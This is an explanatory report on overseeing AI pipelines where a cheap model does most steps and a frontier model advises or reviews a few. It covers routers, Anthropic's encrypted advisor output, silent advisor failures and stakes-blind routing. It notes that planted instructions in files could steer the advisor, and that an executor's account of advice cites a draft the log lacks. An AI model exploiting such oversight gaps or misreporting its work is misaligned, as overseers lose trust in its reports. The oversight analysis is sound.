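# Overseeing AI pipelines in which a frontier model handles only a few decisive steps

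## How work is divided between cheap and frontier models

A multi-model AI pipeline completes a task by calling two or more AI models that differ in strength and price. In many such pipelines, a cheap model carries out most of the steps, and a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive on the market, handles a few, such as a plan, a correction or a final review. Companies build these pipelines to save money. They are hard to oversee because the frontier model's few steps can determine the outcome while leaving very little text in the logs.

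Here, "model" means a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text usually a little shorter than an English word. Suppliers charge by the token, and charge more for writing than for reading. An agent is a model running in a loop, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. The harness is the code around the model, which feeds the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). A tool call is a request from the model that the harness carries out, such as searching a folder or running a test. Some tool calls only read, while others are state-changing actions, which alter something outside the model by writing a file, sending a message or making a payment. The trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results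 in one task. The deployer is the organisation that puts the pipeline to use.

Suppose a booking website shows some customers the wrong date, and a coding agent receives the bug report. Over about forty steps it searches the code, opens files, writes a test that reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. Nearly all of this is routine. The exception is choosing where to make the repair, because the fault could lie in the code that displays dates or in the code that stores them. If the storage code is at fault, patching the display would hide the symptom while the database kept recording wrong dates. This choice is a decisive step, meaning that replacing it with a different one would substantially change the outcome.

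### Four arrangements

A router chooses which model handles a request or step before that model runs. It is often part of a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and its model suppliers. The choice can cover a whole session or a single step. The coding-agent company Factory routes by session, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Not Diamond, a start-up, predicts the best model for an agent's next step from the request and the conversation so far, according to Goldman (2026) in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a technical report from TokenRhythm Technologies, which has its own router, argues for routing by step because the capability a step needs depends on what has already happened. Formatting a short tool call takes very little capability, while recovering from a failed check may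 take a lot. With the date bug, a session-level router would have to choose a model from the customer's complaint alone, and fixing a wrong date on a web page looks easy.

In a cascade, the cheap model attempts the fix first, something checks the attempt, and the harness calls the strong model only if the attempt looks inadequate. Passing work up to a stronger model is called escalation. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2,289 studies of selective computation, lists the usual checks: a verifier, a scoring model, or the confidence the cheap model assigned to its own tokens. For coding agents, the test suite is an obvious check, but a patch that corrects only the display would pass every test that checks only the screen. The strong model would then never run, and the trace would show a task finished cheaply at the first attempt. When the check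 does catch the error, the deployer pays for both attempts.

In the third arrangement, the cheap model is the executor throughout, carrying out each step of the task and calling the tools. At a difficult point it consults an advisor, a stronger model that returns advice but takes no action. Anthropic's advisor tool works this way. Ten steps into the date bug, for example, the executor might query the advisor about the source of the fault. The advisor's two-sentence reply identifies the storage code, and the executor makes the edit. The cheap model therefore takes every state-changing action in the trace, even those determined by the advice.

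A frontier model can also plan a task or review the result, while cheap worker models do the steps in between. Uber gives smaller tasks to subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) running on cheaper models. In a later issue of *The Pulse*, Gergely lists this among the measures that cut Uber's cost per AI session by 52%, though that total also reflects open models, caching and many other changes. In this design, the plan determines what the workers look at. If the plan is to correct the date format in the display module, no worker has a reason to open the storage code, and a reviewer who receives only the finished patch may not have one either.

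Real systems mix these designs. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 combined several kinds of control loop, such as planning first and then repeating an edit-and-test cycle. The agents had converged on similar basic tools but differed widely in how they used more than one model. A cheap model can also influence a strong one. Marshall reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant context and then sends the prompt to a larger model. The cheaper model therefore determines what the larger one receives at the handoff, the point at which one model takes over from another with whatever context the pipeline passes on.

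### What the division costs

Let the strong model cost 20 times as much per token as the cheap one, and let it write 3% of the tokens. If a token from the cheap model costs 1 unit, the average token in the mixed pipeline costs

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.97 + 0.60 = 1.57 units,

against 20 units if the strong model writes everything. The bill falls by about 92%. Of the 1.57 units that remain, 0.60 goes to the strong model, so 3% of the tokens account for 38% of the spending. In general, a strong model that writes a share s of the tokens at r times the price takes sr / (1 − s + sr) of the bill. At a ratio of 20 it reaches half the bill when it writes just under 5% of the tokens.

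A price ratio of 20 is towards the high end of the usual range, since Gergely puts the gap between an average cheap model and a state-of-the-art one at 10 to 20 times. The gap can be smaller between one supplier's models. *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*, 赵's report on research by the bank UBS in June 2026, lists output prices from $5 per million tokens for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to $50 for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a ratio of 10. At that ratio, the strong model's share of the bill in the example drops from 38% to 24%.

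The sum so far leaves out the cost of reading input, which matters a great deal for agents. An agent typically sends its accumulated history back to the model at every step, so the input grows with each call. Rombaut cites earlier measurements of this "token snowball". Suppliers reduce the cost by caching, which means they keep the processed form of text a model has already read and charge less to reuse it. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes a price for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. A model that has not seen the conversation has no cache to reuse, and the paper works through a case in which switching to a model with a lower list price costs more than staying with the one that already has the history cached.

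The effect on the date bug can be calculated with invented but plausible quantities. Suppose the advisor is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Marshall prices at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the executor costs a twentieth as much. The executor takes 40 steps, writes 9,700 tokens in all and reads an average of 10,000 per step. The advisor answers twice, writes 300 tokens in all and reads 10,000 each time at full price.

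| What the bill counts | Mixed pipeline | Strong model alone | Advisor's share of the mixed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens only | $0.03 | $0.40 | 38% |
| Written and read tokens, no caching | $0.35 | $3.60 | 49% |
| Written and read tokens, with 90% of the reading in the 40 steps cached at a tenth of the price | $0.22 | $1.01 | 78% |

The advisor writes 3% of the tokens in every row. When the costs of reading and caching are included, the advisor accounts for more than three-quarters of the spending, and the saving falls from a factor of about 13 to a factor of between four and five.

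Model prices don't include the cost of mistakes. *Agentic Routing* points out that a cheap decision at one step may lead to expensive retries, repairs and rebuilt context later. Rombaut cites measurements in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. A poor early step can therefore increase the cheap model's share of the trace, since most of the extra text comes from the executor trying to fix the resulting problems.

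### From research idea to common product

Dividing work between cheap and frontier models predates today's agents. In 2023 *FrugalGPT*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, described a cascade that tried models in sequence and stopped once a scoring model judged an answer reliable enough. A year later *RouteLLM* trained a router on human preferences between chatbot answers to choose a model before running any. Both are now dated as products, and both dealt mainly with single questions rather than long tasks that use tools. Methods derived from them are still in use. Xue and colleagues describe later work that extends RouteLLM to choose a model afresh at each turn of a conversation.

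Routing reached the general public with OpenAI's GPT-5, which switched between models inside ChatGPT, according to 潘's article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It became a business because coding agents are expensive. They can run for hours on frontier models, and Goldman describes developers coming back from lunch to find that an agent has spent thousands of dollars. By mid-2026 the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot both had an "Auto" setting that picks the model for the user.

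OpenRouter, a marketplace and gateway for models, shows how large the trade has become, with 8 million users and 400 models in May, according to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026). The payments company Stripe confirmed in August that it would buy OpenRouter. Stripe disclosed no price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Stripe announced the completed purchase on November 10 (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援*, 2026). OpenRouter's automatic router gives some idea of how work is divided between models. It picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time, according to 潘.

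It is harder to tell how many companies work this way, because the surveys cited here cover different things and none measures how often a frontier model handles only a few decisive steps. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports that 52% of organisations chain or orchestrate several models and that the average organisation relies on seven. Those figures come from F5, a technology vendor, and a chain of models need not involve any routing by difficulty. In a Capgemini survey of 500 senior executives, only a fifth of businesses had fundamentally re-evaluated their tools, processes or model routing, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Rising AI costs push enterprises towards multi-model strategies*. More than three in five expected to adopt a multi-model strategy within 12 months, choosing models dynamically by cost, capability, risk and speed. Not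 Diamond's chief executive told Goldman that most companies still send everything to the most powerful model, but Not Diamond sells routers and so has some interest in saying this. Together, these sources suggest that using several models is already common, but that more companies plan to select models dynamically than have thought through how to do it.

The reported savings vary widely with the work. *Agentic Routing* reports cost reductions of roughly 90% on one agent benchmark and 43% on another, both from the vendor's own tests. AT&T's costs for some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% after it adopted a router, while quality fell by 2%, according to company figures that Gergely relays. This may be an excellent bargain, but an average doesn't show whether quality fell slightly everywhere or seriously in one case out of fifty. The second would matter far more to whoever is accountable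 for the system.

Research has not yet filled the gap. Mai and colleagues found that publications are growing fastest on delegation among agents, the area where experiments least often isolate the effect of routing. They judged 48% of the comparisons they appraised in that area to be at high risk of bias, compared with 38% across the whole literature.

### Tokens, money and influence

A model's share of the tokens, its share of the cost and its share of the influence on the outcome are three different quantities. In the date bug, the advisor wrote 3% of the tokens and accounted for 38% to 78% of the cost, depending on which charges are included. Its influence depends on what the executor would have done without the advice. If the executor would have patched the display, those 300 tokens led it to repair the database instead of corrupting it. If it was going to work on the storage code anyway,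 the advice added substantial cost without changing the outcome.

An overseer can read token counts from the trace and costs from the invoice, but neither shows how much a step influenced the outcome. Influence depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the only direct way to measure it is to replace the step and let the task continue. Influence also doesn't add up to 100% across steps, because more than one step can be decisive. For example, a fix that needs both a correct diagnosis and a correct edit will fail if either is wrong.

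The cost of a model call is a poor guide to its influence on the result. OpenRouter's Chris Clark told Goldman that many tasks are already "intelligence-saturated", meaning that a stronger model brings no improvement. Expensive calls add very little on those tasks, but a cheap model that selects the context, as Adobe's does, may shape the result for a fraction of a cent.

There is some evidence that rare steps matter out of proportion to their number. Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel of three software agents, in which mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its next action made up 0.5–4.8% of steps but correlated strongly with failure. The mismatches may not have caused the failures, since an agent already in difficulty may produce more of them. Still, a reviewer who read only typical steps would have missed the best warning sign in the data.

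Ordinary review practice tends to produce that kind of reading because logs grow with the number of calls and the amount of text, so a random sample consists mostly of the executor's routine work. The date bug involves 42 model calls, two of them to the advisor. A reviewer who picks five at random will miss both advisor calls about 77% of the time. Reading more traces in the same way mostly turns up more file searches and test runs.

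So the overseer first has to know whether to monitor the advice, the handoff, the state-changing action, or several of these. It is also unclear who is responsible when one company supplies the executor, another the advisor and a third the router. The co-founder of the routing company Tetrate told Marshall that some customers no longer care which model they get and tell the company to "put whatever string you want" in the model setting. If the date bug comes back, such a customer may be unable to name the model that misjudged it, let alone decide who should answer for the damage. Evaluators also miss problems when they test each model separately, or score only the finished patch, and never examine the point where one model's judgement became another model's instructions.

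## What the strong model sees, says and leaves on record

Anthropic documents its advisor tool in enough detail to show how one model's judgement becomes another's instructions. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced the tool in April of that year, and the company still labels it a beta. Anthropic's model families run from the inexpensive Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and a typical pairing uses Sonnet as the executor and Opus as the advisor.

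### One call, step by step

The deployer adds the advisor to the executor's tools and specifies an advisor model. The executor then determines when to call it. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes what happens during a call.

The executor calls the advisor through a tool call whose parameter field is always empty, and anything the executor put there would not reach the advisor. Anthropic's server instead builds the advisor's input from the executor's full transcript, which includes the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The advisor reads this transcript as quoted material, under a separate system prompt that Anthropic supplies.

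The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. It reasons about the transcript and writes its advice. The server then drops the reasoning and passes only the advice to the executor, which continues the task. This all happens within a single request, during which the deployer sees the output pause.

The advice usually runs to 400–700 tokens, but the advisor writes 1,400–1,800 tokens per call including its reasoning, so the deployer pays for roughly three times as much text as the executor receives. The date-bug calculation allowed 300 tokens for two answers, which is too few by this measure. At 1,600 tokens each, the two answers would make up a quarter of everything the models wrote, though most of the added text would not appear in the trace. The advisor's share of the bill with caching would rise from 78% to 85%.

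The empty request limits the executor's control over the question less than it seems to, because the executor's own text is part of the transcript. If the evidence and the advice conflict, Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the executor to call again and ask "which constraint breaks the tie?" Deployers can address the advisor too. The most effective prompt Anthropic found for shortening the advice was a line in the user's message that began with the word "Advisor". Web pages and files that the executor has read also enter the transcript, so a deployer should test whether instructions planted there can steer the advisor.

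The executor also determines what evidence the advisor sees. Suppose the executor had opened only the display code before consulting the advisor about the date bug. The advisor might well suggest checking the storage code, but it couldn't read that code itself, so its diagnosis would depend on what the executor had read.

### What the deployer can read

The deployer receives a response containing the empty call and a result. The result holds the advice in plain text if the advisor is Opus 4.8, but in encrypted form if it is the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic describes the encrypted text as "an opaque blob that you cannot read". The deployer sends this block back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the advice into the executor's prompt, so the executor reads plain text with either advisor.

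| Part of the consultation | Opus 4.8 as advisor | Opus 5.5 as advisor |
|---|---|---|
| That a call took place, and when | Readable | Readable |
| The transcript sent to the advisor | Readable | Readable, except for earlier advice |
| The advisor's reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| The advice | Readable | Encrypted |
| Token counts | Readable | Readable |
| Error code, if the call failed | Readable | Readable |

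In an example from *Advisor*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, 2026), a Sonnet 5 agent designs the part of a payments system that issues refunds, with Opus 5 as its advisor. Phones on poor connections resend their requests, so a bad design could refund a customer twice. The agent consults the advisor once, which costs $0.07 of the session's $0.21. The printed log has only a marker for redacted content in place of the advice. The agent then lists seven changes that it attributes to the advisor, such as storing each request as a record so that a repeat can't pay out again.

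The changes are sensible and the list may be accurate, but the list is the cheap model's account of what the strong model wrote, and the deployer has no original to check it against. The executor also compares the finished design with an "initial draft", although the log Avilla prints shows no draft before the consultation.

Readable advice is becoming harder to get. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Advisor tool* listed only Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as advisors, and its sample code returned plain text. The current version's sample code uses Opus 5.5 and returns encrypted text. Deployers can't always go back to an older advisor, because Anthropic requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the executor. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* warns that some agent models pair only with advisors that return redacted advice. Upgrading the executor can therefore leave the deployer without a readable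 record.

The record can also change without any decision by the deployer. Avilla notes that Anthropic sets readability by policy for each advisor model and can change the policy without changing the interface. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* says that setting the advisor to "opus" in Claude Code, its coding agent, selects a default version that advances with new releases. A routine software update could therefore replace a readable advisor with an encrypted one.

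The advisor's token counts are easy to miss because the top-level totals in each response cover only the executor. The advisor's tokens appear in a separate list called `usage.iterations`. In Anthropic's example, the top-level total is 531 output tokens, and the advisor wrote another 1,612. A dashboard that reads only the top-level total would miss the advisor's tokens, which make up three-quarters of the output and are billed at the advisor's rate. The main limit on output length also doesn't apply to the advisor, which needs its own cap. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, does include the advisor's tokens in its session totals, so a company using both products can't compare their totals directly.

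The tool's documentation, the Managed Agents documentation and Avilla's tutorial don't explain why Anthropic encrypts the advice. Anthropic may want to stop competitors from training models on it, but this is only a guess, and it is weakened by the fact that a customer can send the same transcript to Opus 5.5 as an ordinary request and read the answer.

### What Anthropic keeps

Some organisations have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the advisor tool as eligible. Under such an agreement, when Opus 5.5 is the advisor, the only lasting copy of the advice is in the deployer's log, and the deployer can't decrypt it. As an exception, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that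 look for misuse.

The advisor tool's data-handling note includes the qualification "Excludes Covered Models", which concerns data retention. Covered Models are those that Anthropic considers a substantial step up in capability and an elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and of its restricted counterpart, Mythos. All six can act as advisors, but Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days.

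A deployer with a zero-retention agreement must normally turn on retention for the workspace that uses one of these models. Each advisor call carries the full transcript, so even one call gives Anthropic the history of the whole task up to that point. Anthropic is temporarily letting some eligible customers keep zero retention with Fable while it introduces an option to store the retained data in the customer's own cloud.

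According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company retains data because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open content that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

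Anthropic keeps this data to catch misuse, so a deployer shouldn't count on it when investigating its own failures. Anthropic normally deletes it after 30 days, and a wrong refund might not be discovered until later. Managed Agents keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, but there too the customer sees only a placeholder for encrypted advice.

### When the advice does not arrive

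If a call to the advisor fails, the executor receives an error code and continues without the advice, and the request still succeeds. Anthropic lists codes for an overloaded advisor, a rate limit, a timeout, a missing model, a transcript too long for the advisor to read, and calls beyond a maximum set by the deployer. A rate limit on the executor, by contrast, makes the whole request fail, which is hard to overlook in the harness.

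Continuing without advice keeps agents running, which is probably what most customers want most of the time. But an agent can then miss the most important step in a task while everything else looks normal. In the date bug, an overloaded advisor would leave one error code in a forty-step trace. The executor might then patch the display and pass its tests, and the deployer would see a completed task.

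These failures could cluster in certain tasks or at certain times. Transcripts outgrow the advisor's limit only on long tasks, which may be where agents most need advice. The advisor also shares its rate limit with the deployer's direct calls to the same model, so heavy use elsewhere in the company could cut off advice to many agents at once.

Claude Code displays a line when the advisor has reviewed the work, declined to advise or failed. But if Anthropic's server rejects the pairing of executor and advisor, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor. In Anthropic's words, "you see no error and get no advisor calls". Some privacy settings, such as disabling telemetry, may also disable the advisor, because Claude Code turns it on through a flag that it fetches from Anthropic.

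Advice can also arrive incomplete. When Anthropic capped the advisor at 1,024 tokens per call on a hard reasoning benchmark, the cap cut off about 10% of answers. A cap of 2,048 cut off almost none and reduced the average length to about a seventh, with no detectable loss of quality, but each setting had only 40 attempts, too few to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy. A deployer who sets a cap can see when it has cut an answer short, even if the answer is encrypted.

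### What the advice adds

In Anthropic's launch results, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software-repair problems, and cost 11.9% less per task. Anthropic averaged five trials of 300 problems in nine programming languages. However, Sonnet alone ran with step-by-step reasoning on, while the advised version ran with reasoning off and a special coding prompt. The comparison therefore mixes three changes, and some of the saving may come from switching off the reasoning.

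The large gain was on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on the 1,266 questions alone and 41.2% with the Opus advisor. This comparison is cleaner because reasoning was off in both runs and the advised version didn't use the special prompt. With that many questions, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, though it cost 85% less.

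In a later test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable's own score on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, at 63% of the cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* relays these figures from Anthropic and adds that the executor called Fable roughly once per task. The report omits Sonnet 5's score without an advisor, so readers can't tell how much that call improved the result. If Sonnet alone reached 85% of Fable's score, for example, the advice would add only about seven percentage points.

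Results were less favorable in a small insurance exercise. In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, another Anthropic tutorial, Lehrburger (2026) had agents decide ten fictional car-insurance claims and ran each setup twice. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and uses its tools.

| Setup | Correct decisions out of 10 (two runs) | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 7 and 4 | $0.02 |
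| Haiku with Opus advisor | 9 and 7 | $0.11 |
| Sonnet alone, low effort | 9 and 8 | $0.05 |
| Sonnet with Opus advisor, low effort | 8 and 8 | $0.06 |
| Sonnet alone, medium effort | 10 and 10 | $0.05 |

Haiku improved with an advisor, but it then cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which made no mistakes. Ten claims are too few to rank the setups with any confidence, so the pattern of errors is more informative. According to Lehrburger, Haiku got the claims right when it consulted the advisor, and its mistakes were borderline cases that it decided without asking. Haiku needed the same judgement to recognise a hard case as to decide it, and it lacked that judgement.

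### Getting the executor to ask

An executor that never requests advice produces no error code. Anthropic reports that executors request it too rarely in some kinds of work, particularly coding, and has tested two remedies, a reminder and a rule.

The reminder is a short message that the harness inserts before the executor's second turn if the executor hasn't yet consulted the advisor. It raised the share of tasks passed by about 7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5 as the executor, had no measurable effect with Sonnet, and slightly lowered the share with Opus.

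Timing seems to explain at least some of the variation. In attempts that included a reminder, Haiku called the advisor immediately 98% of the time and Sonnet 74%, whether or not they had learned much about the task. On tasks where the executor would normally have first asked at turn 7 or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3–4 points. The advisor has no tools and relies on the transcript, which contained little at that stage. The early call could also displace a better-timed one.

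The rule is stricter and requires the executor to consult the advisor before its first file write, file edit or state-changing command, even for a one-line edit. Anthropic calls it "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment", so the executor doesn't have to recognise that a step is hard. A prompt for Haiku that included the rule raised pass rates on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 points, but nearly the same prompt lowered accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4 points. With Opus as the executor, a similar rule improved results by 7–10 points on tasks where Opus had consulted the advisor too rarely, but it also caused unnecessary calls, and the net effect on mixed work was roughly zero. The rule was only part of each prompt, and Anthropic added the exemption for read-only commands after these measurements, so the results don't isolate the effect of the current rule.

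The rule is attractive to an overseer because it puts the consultation before the action. But it is only an instruction in a prompt, and the executor may not follow it. Anthropic's interface can force some executors to call the advisor, but several recent models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, reject that setting. A deployer who needs a guarantee has to build it into the harness, for example by blocking every write until a successful advisor result appears in the trace. If the advice is encrypted, the harness can confirm that it arrived but not that it supported the write.

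The rule also covers only the first such action. Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the executor to consult the advisor again at the end of the task, but to save or commit its work first in case the session ends while the advisor is running. That is sensible for a file, which the executor can correct afterwards, but a payment or an email to a customer would already have been sent before the final review.

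### What this means for oversight

The design helps an overseer in three ways. The executor can't send the advisor a selective summary of the task, because the server forwards the whole transcript. The advisor can't act, so the deployer can control every state-changing action through the executor's tools and permissions. If the advice is readable, a reviewer can compare it with what the executor did next.

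Encryption removes that comparison. Suppose the executor consults the advisor about the date bug, edits the storage code and corrupts the bookings. The advisor may have recommended the wrong repair, or the executor may have misapplied or ignored the right one. The deployer would have to explain the damage without knowing which happened. Departures from the advice are a normal part of the design, since Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the executor to give the advice "serious weight" but to adapt if a step fails or the evidence contradicts it.

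Asking the executor to restate the advice, as Avilla's prompt partly does, produces a readable account but not an independent one. The deployer could instead pair Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, an older advisor that returns plain text, or write its own code to send the transcript to a newer model and save the reply. That code should forward the full transcript automatically, because an executor that writes its own question can leave out whatever doesn't suit its current plan. For refunds or bookings, which someone may have to justify months later, readable advice from an older model is probably worth more than slightly better advice that nobody at the company can read.

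## Deciding which steps go to the strong model

An executor that asks for advice chooses which steps the strong model sees, whereas a router makes that choice from outside, usually by estimating difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual design, in which a classifier or a set of hand-written rules scores the request and a threshold on that score determines which model handles it. This is a sensible way to save money, but an overseer has more reason to care about the consequences of a wrong answer than about difficulty.

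Difficulty and stakes vary separately, as four steps from the booking website show.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reword a log message | Delete a directory of old booking files |
| Hard | Work out why a test for an abandoned prototype is slow | Decide whether the display code or the storage code produces the wrong date |

A router that scores only difficulty correctly leaves the log message to the cheap model and sends the date bug to the strong one. But it also has the strong model study the prototype unnecessarily, and it leaves the deletion to the cheap model because the command is one line long. Checking whether the directory holds the only copy of last year's bookings might take real work, but the command doesn't show that.

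Escalating an easy step can be worthwhile even if the cheap model rarely gets it wrong, because a mistake may be very expensive. Escalation is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by the cost of a failure, exceeds the extra price of the strong model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model costs 8 cents more per step. On the deletion, it lowers the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.5%, and a mistake costs $20,000, so escalation saves $100 on average. On the prototype, it lowers the chance from 40% to 10%, but a mistake costs only 20 cents in rework, so escalation saves 6 cents on average, which is less than its price. A router that escalates steps by difficulty would send the prototype to the strong model and not the deletion.

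The calculation assumes that the strong model is better at the step. If both models would delete the same wrong directory, using the strong model won't help, and the deployer needs a backup or human approval.

### Scoring each step

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, built a small classifier that chooses a model for each step of an agent's task. It extracts five features before the model call:

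- the type of task, which can be planning, reasoning, retrieving, generating, formatting or verifying
- the depth of reasoning, estimated from conditional clauses and words such as "compare"
- the number of tool calls the step needs
- the required output format
- how much of the model's context limit the accumulated history fills

The classifier then picks one of four price tiers. In the experiments, the tiers ranged from GPT-4o, at $15 per million output tokens, to a small Llama model at $0.18.

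To train AgentRouter, Paul and Nandy ran the steps of 6,250 tasks on all four model tiers and labelled each step with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the frontier model's quality. They assumed the earlier steps had also gone to their cheapest adequate tier, so the labels account for the weaker context a mixed pipeline produces. On 2,400 new tasks, AgentRouter cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the quality of using GPT-4o for every step. RouteLLM, applied step by step, cut costs by 31.4% and kept 94.2% of the quality.

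None of the five features measures stakes or reversibility, and the six task types don't include taking an action. An instruction to delete a directory involves one tool call and no conditional clauses, so it would probably go to a low tier. Training wouldn't correct this, because the penalty for choosing too weak a model grows with how many tiers too low the choice is, and is the same for a summary as for a deletion.

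AgentRouter also misses some of the steps that are hard by its own definition. Of the 18,720 steps in the test, about 2,660 (14.2%) needed the frontier model. The classifier identified 82.1% of these. The rest went to a weaker model, about 476 steps in all, or one for every five tasks.

AgentRouter scores the finished task and, if the quality is too low, repeats the failed steps with the frontier model. This suits text better than actions, because redoing a bad summary is harmless, but repeating a payment could send the money twice, and a second attempt can't restore a deleted directory. AgentRouter also needs to know or estimate the sequence of steps in advance, so it doesn't work for an agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result, like the one fixing the date bug. Paul and Nandy advise practitioners to validate the routing in their own domain before any high-stakes use.

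*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk while the task is under way. At each step, a small model proposes five candidate actions, and a lightweight program called a verifier scores their quality. A router then estimates the probability that the small model will fail the task if it carries on. It bases this estimate on 15 numbers drawn from the verifier's scores, the small model's uncertainty, the length of the history and other signals. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the strong model takes the step.

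The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases scored at 30% really do end in failure. The threshold then follows from the costs:

threshold = (cost of a strong step − cost of a cheap step) / cost of a failure

Hemadri and colleagues set the strong model's cost at 50 times the small model's, so if a small-model step costs 1 unit, escalating adds 49. If a failure costs 490 units, the router escalates when the risk of failure reaches 49/490, or 10%. If a failure costs 49,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The formula can therefore account for a step's stakes, but R2V uses the same failure cost for every step.

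The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the share of steps that went to the strong model in brackets. The figures are averages over four small models working with unreliable tools and incomplete information.

| Method | Programming (HumanEval+) | Simulated household tasks (TextWorld) | Shell commands (TerminalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
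| Escalation on token uncertainty | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
| Hand-written rules | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| R2V | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Router with hindsight | 98.6% (8.1%) | 98.6% (35.4%) | 97.8% (18.4%) |
| Strong model alone | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

R2V clearly beats escalation based on token uncertainty, the signal that many cascades use. On the household tasks, the small model failed more than a third of the time without ever being uncertain enough to trigger a call to the strong model. The shell result is less secure because the held-out test set had only about 13 tasks, 15% of the benchmark's 89.

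"Risk" here means only the risk that the task will fail, because the training labels count every step in a failed run as risky and every step in a successful run as safe. If the agent fixes the date bug but also deletes a directory that no test checks, the run counts as a success and the deletion is labeled safe. The shell verifier does use the command's category, but only to predict whether the task will succeed.

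Leaving the decision to the cheap model, as Anthropic's advisor tool does, creates a different problem, because models differ in how readily they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) used yes-or-no predictions to test when models act and when they escalate. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points in their implicit thresholds, and two sizes of Qwen3.5 differed by 25. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. Real agents face more complicated choices, but a deployer who swaps one cheap model for another should expect the escalation policy to change too, even if no settings change.

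### Stakes in a long session

At least one commercial router now scores stakes directly. Cloudflare, which sells a model gateway, announced its Auto Router on September 30, 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that evaluates a request's complexity and weighs expected output quality against token costs. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

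Ten points is a lot, though it could be acceptable if the extra failures fell on low-stakes requests. InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how information about the stakes is retained through a long agent session. For example, a user might mention at the start that the booking files have no backup, and forty steps later the agent might issue an ordinary-looking command to clear space.

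A test by LiteLLM, another maker of gateway software, shows how easily a classifier can lose this kind of information. In *Auto Router v1.97*, Lo gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then replies "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that sees only the latest message may call it simple because it is three words long, although it authorises substantial work.

Lo compared the router's choices with reference labels on 36 replies that made sense only with earlier messages as context. The two agreed 14% of the time when the classifier was given no history, 47% when it was given one earlier message and 78% when it was given two. Adding more history did not improve agreement further. The reference labels are based on the assumption that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves, and Lo acknowledges that this favours the new method. Even so, the classifier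 got most of these approvals wrong when it had no history.

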